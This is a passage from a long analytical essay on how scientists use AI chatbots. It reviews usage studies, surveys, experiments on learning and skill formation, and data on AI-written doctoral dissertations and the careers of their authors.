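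Social scientists may draft with AI less than other researchers do, and use may have changed in the half year between the two sources. The classifier may also have labeled some editing as drafting. If a scientist pastes in a clumsy paragraph and asks for a better one, the session could fit either label, and the classifier got about three in ten specific tasks wrong even on artificial examples. People may also underreport drafting, as Gray suspected from authors' disclosure statements. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right, and the question matters because the worry about losing the thinking that writing involves applies far more to drafting than to editing.

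### Who supplies the idea

About 68% of the academics in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. *What Do Scientists Use AI For?* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, explains that three relevant messages were enough to be counted. The average participant sent about 319 scientific messages in the five weeks studied, and three is about 1% of that total. Many scientists ask for help with ideas, but not very often, so the 68% doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that ideas and hypotheses made up only 4.2% of Claude sessions.

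Zhidongxi also gives the division of labour in these conversations:

- In about 36% of the messages, the scientist had an idea and asked ChatGPT to improve it.
- In about 35%, the scientist supplied a specific question for ChatGPT to work on.
- In about 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose the question.
- The remaining 6% or so fitted none of these descriptions.

The scientist supplied the starting point about three times as often as ChatGPT did. Liao and colleagues add that scientists still looking for a direction often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, while those developing a particular question usually supplied the starting point themselves.

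This is reassuring about most conversations but less so about credit, because some messages matter more than others. Suppose Marta asks for ten possible questions about moths, discards nine and spends three years on the tenth. The records would contain one request for a proposal among hundreds of messages about code and punctuation, but that request determined the subject of her dissertation. They also wouldn't show whether the tenth question came from somebody's 2015 paper. In Xu's article, Liao calls the number of AI-generated ideas that end up in finished papers an important open question.

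Scientists seem to care about keeping the work of coming up with ideas. The 528 people in Anthropic's survey ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, although ideas were among the things scientists asked Claude about least. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic suggested that some scientists may prefer to develop their own ideas, others may think AI is bad at it, and some brainstorming may happen in sessions labeled as something else. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a version of the product made for researchers, the share for ideas was 8%.

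Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant whom Xu quotes, worries that AI will draw scientists towards the same fashionable topics. The scientists in Google's survey reported leaning towards safer questions, which gives her worry some support, but they also reported more insights from other fields. The same scientist could now be reading more widely and still choosing a cautious project.

### Hours saved and hours spent checking

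Scientists in Google's survey reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Most of that time went back into research. This roughly matches the foraging model of Duede and colleagues, in which scientists also spend the time they save on more work.

OpenAI asked its 251 respondents how long the same work, at the same quality, would take them without AI. Across eight kinds of research activity, they estimated that it would take 1.9 times as long on average. The estimate was 2.83 times as long for software and coding and 1.35 times for research administration, according to Zhidongxi. By these estimates, AI cut coding time by about 65% and administration time by about 26%.

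These answers fit Google's if the ratio of 1.9 applies to only about eight hours of work a week, which would have taken about fifteen without AI. If the ratio applied to a whole 40-hour week, that week would contain work that once took 76 hours, and the saving would be 36 hours, about five times what Google's respondents reported. The eight-hour figure seems plausible, but it means that "AI makes scientists almost twice as fast" applies only to the tasks they use it for.

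Both numbers are self-reported time savings, and people find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville says in Xu's article that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. The reported savings may also include time on tasks that people would otherwise have skipped. If an LLM makes three extra figures for Marta, she can truthfully say that it saved her a day of work, even though she would never have drawn them by hand.

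Checking the output uses up some of the time saved. In OpenAI's survey, 45.4% of respondents named the time needed to check and correct answers as a difficulty, more than named any other. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists spend substantial time verifying what AI gives them. An estimate of seven hours saved is therefore useful only if respondents have already subtracted this time. If Marta saves seven hours on a script but spends three, the ones from which she learns most, finding out what it did with her gardens, her net saving is four hours. She may well remember it as seven.

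OpenAI's message records seem to measure checking better than people's memories do. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of requests overall and 38% of writing requests. They followed up more often when a request needed more expertise. This is consistent with scientists staying in charge, and it is one of the more encouraging findings in the three studies.

According to EconoTimes, a follow-up was the next message about a scientific task in the same conversation, provided it came within seven days and asked for clarification, checking or revision. If Marta takes the script away and checks it properly, reading every line and discovering the missing gardens herself, that doesn't count as a follow-up, but glancing at the result and asking for a shorter title does. The true rate of careful checking could therefore be well above or well below a third.

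Saving time may also create work at later stages of research. In Google's survey, about 41% of scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from computing and analysis towards physical experiments and validation. Similarly, 51.8% of OpenAI's respondents said that a shortage of time or staff limited their research, and 25.5% cited difficulty in validating or reproducing results.

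A longer list of hypotheses can help a scientist choose a better one to test, but each one still has to be tested. This makes it a little less impressive that 98% of OpenAI's respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. About half of the reasons they gave concerned doing research tasks faster, which helps less when the next task has to wait for a field season, as it can in research on moths.

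### Surveys by publishers and journals

Scientific publishers have been running surveys about AI for longer, and they did not limit respondents to users of one company's chatbot. Elsevier surveyed 2,999 researchers and clinicians in 123 countries between December 2023 and February 2024. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey*, 54% had used AI and 31% used it for work.

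A later survey by the publisher Wiley, with nearly 5,000 researchers from over 70 countries, found more use. The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* reports that 45% of the first 1,043 respondents used AI tools in their research, and 81% of these users chose ChatGPT. By mid-2025, Wiley's figure for using AI to help with writing was over 70%. These surveys asked different questions, so their results don't show a precise trend.

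Reported AI use depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the survey of social scientists, 81% said yes to "Have you previously used genAI models to aid your research process?", a question to which anyone who had tried it once could truthfully say yes. Only 20% regularly used a coding agent, with regular use defined by Anthropic as more than once a week. The same survey could therefore be reported as showing either that nearly everyone uses AI or that four in five do not regularly use its most powerful form.

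*Nature* polled its readers in June 2026, and many of the roughly 1,900 respondents were afraid of falling behind. Readers who feel strongly about AI were probably the most likely to respond. But this fear gives researchers a reason to delegate even when they would rather not, so high use in any of the other surveys is weak evidence that scientists think the tools are good for them.

### What scientists say about skill and credit

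The main findings of the three company studies concern tasks, hours and expectations, not what scientists learned or who deserved credit. Anthropic's study did mention possible effects on researchers' careers and sense of purpose, but the direct evidence of worry comes from smaller surveys.

In a survey published in *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science*, an article in the Rockefeller University publication Natural Selections, only 21% of respondents were completely untroubled by the use of LLMs in research. This figure doesn't show how serious the others' worries were, since a respondent with one small doubt about invented references would count the same as one who wanted a ban. The article's author, a scientist who finds ChatGPT useful for simple lab protocols, is glad not to have had it for most of their own education, because it might have got in the way of important stages of learning.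 Anthropic, which builds such models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, and some of them raised a similar concern about losing skills, according to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025).

The survey of social scientists included two more general questions, each with a ten-point scale. 88% of respondents gave a score above 5 when asked whether AI makes social scientists less or more productive at "writing publishable papers". They were less hopeful when asked "Do you think AI will make the social sciences worse or better", and 70% gave the field a lower score than they had given productivity.

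Anthropic recruited these respondents by offering them Claude accounts, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. This makes the result more convincing rather than less, because even people who wanted the product expected it to help their publication lists more than their field. The questions don't show why, but respondents may have been thinking of lost skills, too many papers, or other people's bad habits.

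In the same survey, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents every week, while the rate among tenured professors was less than half that. Delegating analysis is therefore most common among the researchers with the most left to learn, which matters if delegation prevents learning. However, junior researchers also do most of the coding, so they have more of it to delegate.

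Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, points in Xu's article to the familiar gap between how widely scientists use AI for writing and how often they disclose it. More than a quarter of the academics in OpenAI's study also used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review. An author who receives such a review cannot tell which judgements are the reviewer's and which are ChatGPT's.

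### What the records leave out

Reading was the largest category in OpenAI's study, and it is the hardest to interpret. Suppose Marta and another student both ask ChatGPT why an analysis should compare gardens and not individual nights. Marta works through the answer until she can explain it to her supervisor. The other student pastes it straight into the methods section. Their messages are identical, so any study of the records will count both as acquiring knowledge. The messages also don't show whether either student would otherwise have asked a postdoc.

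The companies also decide which questions to ask, and a company has little reason to find out whether its customers are becoming worse scientists. OpenAI publicised its study on the same day that it announced, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, that it would offer free access to up to 200,000 researchers. The numbers can still be right, and several are unflattering, such as the 45.4% who complain about checking. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data and that their analyses often answer the labs' own questions. It let three outside groups design studies, though its own staff collected the data.

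The research institute Ai2 has released the full text of more than 250,000 queries to its scientific search tools. The data, described in Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, also include which citations people click and which reports they return to days later. Outsiders can therefore check how often researchers who receive an AI-written summary open the papers it cites. This matters for attribution, although researchers may open a paper without reading it.

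## Controlled experiments on learning, skill and the sense of authorship

Unlike usage records, an experiment can show whether a student learned anything from ChatGPT's answers, because researchers can test the student without the chatbot. In the best experiments, researchers choose at random who may use AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

These studies usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A gain of 0.2 SD would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile, and a gain of 0.7 SD to about the 76th.

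### Chatbots for students

The best-known warning is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some students a version of GPT-4 that would answer their maths questions, and others a tutoring version that offered hints designed by teachers. Students with the unrestricted version did better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a closed-book test in the same 90-minute session, according to *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). Students with the tutoring version scored 0.18 SD higher on the later test than those with the unrestricted one, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

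The experiment probably made copying easier than it is in ordinary life, because the researchers had loaded the homework questions into the chatbot. An immediate test also can't show whether the harm lasts.

Contractor and Reyes got nearly the opposite result in their own experiment. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use any AI tool they liked, and the rest could use none. Everyone then took a test without help and came back a week later for another test and another unaided essay.

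Students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Their second essays were 0.24 SD better. They rated their own knowledge no higher than the other group did, so they don't seem to have noticed that they learned more.

The results after a week are uncertain, since chance alone would produce a test gap that large about 7% of the time. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted to it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

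The experiment's main weakness as evidence about everyday use is that both groups spent the same amount of time learning. Contractor and Reyes fixed the time to find out how much students learn per hour. Outside a laboratory, many people use AI to finish early, and a student who learns 10% more per hour but studies for half as long learns much less overall.

Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments that tested students without AI after they had worked with it. AI therefore usually helped, but many of these studies tested tools built or restricted for teaching, so they are weaker evidence about the ordinary chatbots that most people use.

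### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) set a task much closer to Marta's analysis script. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several jobs at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request.

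In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. Anthropic, which published these unflattering results itself, also reports how 24 of the assisted engineers used the AI:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
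|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

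Weighted by group size, the twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the engineers who worked without AI. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. The first twelve may still have learned less than they would have without AI, because they chose how to use it and may have been stronger programmers who would have scored, say, 80% on their own. Random assignment supports only the conclusion that the AI group as a whole learned less.

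The software site Engineer's Codex points out that the top row contains only two people, and that the quiz left out code writing, the skill AI helps with most. It also objects that learning from a 35-minute tutorial is hardly "skill formation". This last objection is the strongest, and Anthropic concedes that the study doesn't show whether an immediate quiz predicts long-term skill. The choice of questions seems easier to defend, because a scientist whose AI tool writes the code needs above all to read it and notice what is wrong, such as six missing gardens.

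### Essays and brain activity

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues assigned three groups of 18 people from neighbouring universities to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each group kept the same condition for three sessions. The team recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) to estimate how strongly brain areas were working together. This coordination was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools.

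Fifteen of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to correctly quote a sentence from essays they had finished minutes earlier, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups, according to a passage reproduced in *Seriously?*, Neon Vagabond's annotated copy of the paper.

In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote alone and still showed weaker connections. The team saw this as a sign of "cognitive debt", meaning harm that persists after people stop using the tool.

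Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a comment on the study that it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. The study's team may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without explaining how it chose them, and it mostly reported which differences were significant instead of how big they were. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had a greater number of significant connections than the group without tools. Weaker connections might also mean lower motivation or a different strategy, so they don't establish that anyone was thinking less.

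The fourth session is especially weak evidence because participants repeated earlier essay topics, and no group kept using its original tool for comparison.

The gap in quoting is too large to be chance, even with 18 people per group, but its meaning is unclear. The annotated copy records 97 requests for ChatGPT to write the essay, more than twice as many as for anything else. People usually can't quote text they didn't write, even when their memory is undamaged. Stanković and colleagues add that understanding an argument matters more than reciting a sentence from it, and that the search engine group quoted as well as the group without tools. The study does show that people who had an essay written for them hardly knew what was in it, which would itself be worrying in a scientific paper's author.

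### Thirty months of homework

No experiment like these has run for several years, so the best long-term evidence is observational. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for up to 30 months. They compared how marks changed among students who started using AI and among those who never did. Six months after starting, the AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Their scores on the entrance exams for high school and university also fell, by 24% and 18% respectively, but only after about two years.

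The study was not randomised. Its results depend on the assumption that both groups' marks would have moved in parallel without AI, which would fail if students turned to AI when they were losing interest in school or falling behind. The students also self-reported when they started using AI, although teachers had them check the registration dates in their apps.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile, while the median effect in trials of educational programmes is 0.10 SD. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging marks over many subjects narrows the spread, and that the effect is about half as large by the more usual measure. Half the effect would still be about seven times the median.

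The differences among AI users are more persuasive than the overall loss in exam scores. About 81% of AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI, and this group accounted for most of the loss. AI users whose homework took as long as everyone else's did about as well in exams as non-users.

### Explanations, hints and answers

That difference in homework time suggests that how people use AI affects what they learn, but careful students may simply use it more carefully. A better test gives everyone the same AI tool and steers a random subset towards using it as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the one in Turkey. Steering methods included a chatbot that withholds answers, a fixed sequence of prompts, written advice and a requirement to take notes. Later test scores rose in four of the six experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In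 one of the other two, a specially designed tutor taught no more than ChatGPT did. In the other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

Studies of people who chose their own approach had similar results. In one, participants who asked for hints later did 0.29 SD better on unaided problems than those who asked for answers. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the seven students who had ChatGPT do the work produced essays 1.5 SD better than the control group's, but when they wrote alone a week later, they did slightly worse than the controls. Because the group was so small, this result is more an illustration than a finding.

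Contractor and Reyes offer a simple model of why this happens. A student divides effort between reading and writing, and wants both to learn and to hand in a good essay. An AI tutor makes each hour of reading more productive, so the student learns more and has a reason to read more. If AI writes the essay instead, the student's effort and knowledge no longer improve it, so the student cuts back on both reading and writing. Before AI, even a student who cared only about grades had to learn something to get them.

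In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on demand, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. People who find puzzles hard will ask more, which may partly explain their worse performance.

The evidence that attempting a task before asking AI helps people learn is weaker than the evidence for asking AI for explanations. Trying first fits the research on desirable difficulties, and Anthropic suspects that the engineers without AI learned to find errors by getting stuck on them. But the two engineers with the best scores let the AI write the code first and questioned it afterwards.

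An experiment at the University of Minnesota also counts against a strict rule. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz had about 100 law students synthesise sources, apply them to a client's problem and revise a memo, tasks fairly similar to some research writing. Students who used AI early in the process did better later, even when they no longer had it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The main weakness, described by the blog Midwest Frontier AI, is that the comparison group also used AI, as a final editor. So the experiment compares early use with late use, and doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

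On this evidence, whether the person or the LLM goes first matters less than whether the person still does some thinking about the answer. Marta could learn a good deal from a script an LLM wrote for her if she then asked why it contains 34 gardens and not 40.

### What happens to experts

Most of these participants were learning something new. Experts already have a skill and might lose it, or they might be better able to learn from an AI tool's suggestions.

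A randomised trial supports the second possibility. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI assistant for drafting patent claims. According to Contractor and Reyes's summary, senior lawyers who had used the assistant later did better work without it, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognise a good suggestion and remember it. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, by Autor, access to AI came with training in how to use it, so the training may explain some of the improvement. Two of the investigators' listed affiliations are with Google or on its behalf.

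Endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, showed the opposite result. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their hospitals introduced an AI system that flags adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, but it was available only on some days. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the system arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, a relative drop of about a fifth.

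This study was not randomised either. It compares two periods, and the patients, the workload or the choice of which examinations to do without AI may have changed between them. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The study suggests that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, their attention declined rather than their skill, and it might recover quickly. Inattention still harms patients whose adenomas are missed, and readers of papers whose authors have stopped checking. Lenharo also describes accountants who had used automated software (not AI) for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, which looks more like a real loss of skill.

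### Who feels like the author

Experiments on the sense of authorship began with everyday writing. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Draxler and colleagues ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which an AI system wrote personal messages for people to send. Participants tended not to feel they owned the text, but they still presented themselves as its authors and did not credit the AI. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the wording. These findings are weak evidence about scientific bylines, because someone who sends a holiday greeting has no duty to answer for its contents.

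In a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, half of the participants who wrote essays with ChatGPT claimed full ownership of them. The sense of ownership was highest among those who wrote without tools. Stanković and colleagues sensibly point out that participants who felt little ownership may just have been accurately reporting who wrote the essay.

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, tested 297 people with a background in computer science, about 80% of them students. Each participant edited three abstracts of published papers so that reviewers would accept them, for a possible bonus of $15. Participants were randomly assigned to edit either the original abstracts or versions written by GPT-4o, and either to know the source or not.

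| Abstract written by | Participant knew the source | Average edit, in characters | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| People | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Participants who didn't know the source changed the AI's text less than the human text, apparently because it read more smoothly. This fits the worry that fluent writing makes people less critical. Those with doctorates, however, edited the AI's text more heavily. Experience may help people stay critical of fluent text, although other differences between the groups could also explain the result.

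Telling people that a person had written the abstract made them edit it less, perhaps out of deference. Telling them that AI had written it made no clear difference to how much they edited. Acceptance was somewhat higher in the group told that AI had written it, but a difference of that size could still be chance. Hazra and colleagues suggest that editing effort helps explain the higher acceptance, which is puzzling because that group edited least of all.

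In interviews, participants said that knowing the source made them feel more accountable for the text, whether it came from a person or an AI system. This modestly supports disclosure among co-authors as well as to readers. The study's main weakness is that participants edited abstracts of other people's research. Marta, who has spent two summers counting moths, would presumably care more about an abstract of her own work.

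### From students and doctors to scientists

None of the participants was doing their own research, so applying the results to scientists takes some care. The results apply most directly to new doctoral students, who resemble the undergraduates and junior engineers in age and experience. They also have to learn statistics and programming, which a quiz can test reasonably well. If taking answers from AI stops an engineer from learning Trio, it would probably also stop Marta from learning a new statistical method.

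It is much harder to extrapolate from these experiments to research judgement, such as knowing which question to ask or when a result looks wrong. Much of this judgement is tacit knowledge, and no test in the experiments came close to measuring it. Established scientists might benefit, as the senior lawyers did, or get worse, as the endoscopists did.

Incentives also differ. A maths exercise is useful only as practice, so a student who delegates it only saves time. Marta's script produces a real result even if she learns nothing from it. She also has to defend her work to a supervisor and reviewers, which gives her a reason to understand it. But publication can reward a finished paper the way grades reward a finished essay, and in that case the model by Contractor and Reyes predicts that scientists who care mainly about publishing will delegate.

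The AI tools have also changed. Contractor and Reyes used GPT-4o, and some of the engineers spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to their assistant. An agent that carries out a whole analysis needs far less conversation, so its user has fewer chances to learn. Delegation could now do more harm than these experiments found, but newer models may also be better teachers.

The most serious gap is that these experiments mostly compare learning with AI to learning without it, rather than to learning from another person. Marta's alternative to a chatbot is to ask the postdoc down the corridor, who could teach her better than the chatbot even if the chatbot is better than studying alone. Anthropic lists the difference between AI help and human help among the questions its study leaves open.

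### The missing experiment

No published randomised study seems to have followed researchers' own skills over time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general problem that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether they are learning.

A trial lasting the length of a doctorate might be possible. It could randomise the rules for using AI, as the six steering experiments did, but it couldn't ban AI because students would use it anyway. Some laboratories would let new doctoral students use AI as they liked. Others would ask them to make their own attempt first and have the AI explain its work. A third group could get unrestricted use plus a weekly hour with a postdoc, to test whether human contact makes up for what students lose by delegating work to AI.

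Once a year, all the students would take the same tests in person, without AI. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a semester-long trial in a programming course, tested students this way, on paper during the final exam, about six weeks after the teaching it evaluated. For researchers, the tasks might be to plan a study, explain one of their own papers aloud and find the mistake in an analysis. The graders wouldn't know which group anyone belonged to. The students should also do some tasks with AI, since that is how they will work.

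The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

16 / *d*²

participants. For 0.2 SD, about the average in the student experiments, that is 400. Students in the same laboratory share habits, so chance would have to assign whole laboratories, which raises the number to about 480 if each has three students and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between laboratories. If only half of the students followed the rules, the measurable effect would halve and the number needed would quadruple, to about 1,920 per group.

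A cheaper first study could give the winners and losers of OpenAI's lottery for free ChatGPT access a script that silently drops six of 40 gardens from the data, then count how many people in each group notice. Many of the losers will have used another chatbot, which would make any effect look smaller.

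## Doctoral training: dissertations, careers and supervisors' accounts

Nobody has randomly assigned doctoral students to write their dissertations with or without an LLM. Researchers can still compare the careers of students who wrote with AI and students who didn't, because universities archive dissertations and many graduates list their jobs on LinkedIn.

Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, did this for about 226,000 people who earned US doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) between 2019 and May 2026. Their sample includes nearly everyone in the life, physical and mathematical sciences and about 85% of engineers. They studied writing because, like Requarth, they see it as a stage where researchers find flaws in their ideas.

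### Three dissertations in ten

The team ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on every abstract and on a random sample of complete dissertations. Pangram gave them credits and a discount. They concluded that an AI-written abstract is a good indicator of AI writing in the rest of the dissertation.

The study found no AI writing before 2023. AI writing appeared in 1.7% of abstracts in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026, according to Li Huiyu's Chinese-language account of a *Nature* news story about the study. It was most common in mathematics and computer science, at 36%. Students from non-English-speaking countries and students at lower-ranked programmes used AI more.

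Pangram found no AI writing in abstracts from before 2023, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 2% of human abstracts, it would have flagged about 2% in 2019, when students had no chatbot to write them. The 29% is more likely to be too low, at least as a count of everyone who used an LLM for writing. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in 39% of American biomedical papers from 2025, about twice the rate in that year's dissertation abstracts. The two studies cover different fields, which may explain some of the gap, but Pangram may also miss lighter editing.

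Pangram judged 90% of the flagged abstracts to be entirely AI-generated, but an abstract is a very small part of a dissertation. A student who spends five years writing 200 pages and then has an LLM summarise them has skipped little of the training. The check on complete dissertations makes it less likely that most flagged students used an LLM only for the abstract. It can't distinguish a student who had an LLM translate her own chapters from one who had it write them from bullet points.

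Other counts vary widely. Ison, in *Increase in AI-generated text in higher education dissertations from 2020 to 2025*, put AI use in 2024–2025 at 18.3% in STEM and 12.8% in the humanities. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, reports that Gross's team found AI writing in 1.3% of American philosophy dissertations in 2024, 7.8% in 2025 and 11.1% in 2026, with about a quarter of the expected 2026 dissertations analysed. In the Netherlands, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws looked at master's students, some of whom go on to doctorates, and found chatbot text in nearly 60% of the past year's theses, according to Cursor's *RTL* (2026), an article in a Dutch university newspaper.

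### Few rules, few disclosures

Fewer than 5% of the 2026 STEM dissertations disclosed any AI use. Even if all of those were among the 29% with flagged abstracts, more than four in five of the flagged dissertations disclosed no AI use.

Many of these students may not have broken any rule. Gross and colleagues looked for policies at 146 universities in the top American category for research activity and found few that explicitly covered dissertation research. Individual departments may have rules that such a search would miss. The team discloses in its paper that Claude Fable 5.1 drafted parts of the discussion of the findings and of the data appendix, which the team then substantially revised. That is more than most of the students disclosed, but having a model draft these parts is slightly at odds with the argument that researchers find their mistakes by writing.

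A written rule may also have little effect. In *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees*, Lizzie (2025) describes preparing to chair a doctoral defence at the University of British Columbia. The outside examiner had reported that whole paragraphs looked AI-generated. The student had disclosed using AI, but only in one sentence of the preface that Lizzie says she would never have noticed. The university had rules, but she had to hunt for them about 16 hours before the defence. She made a similar complaint under her surname in *PhD students are let down by sector's silence on ChatGPT misuse* (Wolkovich, 2025), arguing that universities' silence leaves doctoral students badly compromised.

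One reader of her blog post had tried banning AI, but nobody obeyed. Five of eight students in a seminar failed for unauthorised AI use after handing in texts with invented sources and misattributed statements. The reader's group is now writing guidelines on how to use AI well.

Some Chinese universities limit a thesis's "AI rate", the score an AI detector gives it. Xinhua's *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses, questions arise* (2026) reports that students whose theses exceed the limit may not defend them. One student revised a thesis five times, and a detector still scored it at 30%. Some detectors have scored passages by Lu Xun, who died in 1936, at over 80%.

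### What the graduates did next

To study careers, Gross and colleagues compared graduates of the same programme in the same cohort. Comparing all graduates would mostly show differences between fields, because computer scientists, for instance, use AI heavily and also have plenty of jobs open to them outside universities.

Among graduates of the same programme and cohort, those whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to enter academic research and more likely to enter industry. The pattern was strongest among students of American origin. Li reports that graduates with US undergraduate degrees were 17% less likely to enter academia and 16% more likely to enter industry if their dissertations contained AI writing. If these are relative differences and, for example, 30 in 100 of those without AI writing entered academia, about 25 in 100 of those with it would have.

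The team treats careers as a possible proxy for the quality of training. For the career gap to be evidence that AI harms training, three things have to be true:

1. Graduates with AI-written dissertations go into academic research less often.
2. They do so because they are less skilled.
3. They are less skilled because they delegated their writing.

The study supports the first claim but doesn't test the other two. The authors say they can't tell whether AI harmed anyone's research ability or why AI users enter academia less often. Gross himself suggests an alternative explanation, that students who plan to leave academia may use AI more because they don't expect anyone to judge them on their dissertations.

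This alternative could easily produce a gap of the size they found. Suppose a programme has 1,000 graduates, and AI affects neither their skills nor their careers. Half want to stay in academia, half want to go into industry, and 80% of each group get what they want. The only other difference is that 20% of those who want to stay in academia write with AI, compared with 30% of those who want to go into industry.

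| | Wrote with AI | Wrote without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to stay in academia | 100 | 400 |
| Wanted to go into industry | 150 | 350 |
| Entered academia | 110 of 250 (44%) | 390 of 750 (52%) |
| Entered industry | 140 of 250 (56%) | 360 of 750 (48%) |

In this invented programme, AI users are 15% less likely to enter academia and 17% more likely to enter industry, almost exactly the reported gaps. A modest difference in AI use between students with different career plans would therefore be enough to produce gaps of this size, though this doesn't prove that career plans explain the real ones.

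Career plans may also change during a doctorate because of AI. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* describes a survey by doctoral students at MIT in which 70% of early-career mathematicians were reconsidering an academic future because of advances in AI. Students who use AI most may be the quickest to conclude that universities will need fewer mathematicians, and may leave academia for that reason rather than because AI has made them worse at mathematics.

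According to the abstract Weinberg quotes, which comes from an earlier version of the paper, AI users were also more likely to enter non-tenure-track roles. That finding is harder to explain by plans to go into industry, because few people choose those roles for the salary. The abstract of the version dated 20 October mentions only industry.

The weaker link among students educated abroad fits several explanations. If they use AI mainly to fix their English, it would replace less of their thinking and so do less harm to their training. Their AI use would also be a weaker sign of their career plans. Visa rules may also limit their choice of jobs.

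If Pangram mislabels students at random, it mixes the two groups together and makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. Errors could create a false gap only if the detector tended to flag students who were heading for industry anyway, for instance because they write in a more standardised style.

Job titles are also a weak measure of expertise. A scientist in a company laboratory may know as much as a professor, and industry pays more and has more posts, as Camille Dickson-Deane of the University of Technology Sydney points out in Li's article. The data also cover only the very start of people's careers, since nearly all the flagged dissertations date from 2024 or later. A first employer has had little time to learn whether a new graduate can spot a bad analysis. If AI helped some students publish more, it may have helped them get academic jobs even though they learned less, and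 the career data would then hide the harm.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be a record of the careers students wanted before they began writing. If AI users still entered academia less often than classmates with the same original plans, differences in those plans couldn't explain the gap.

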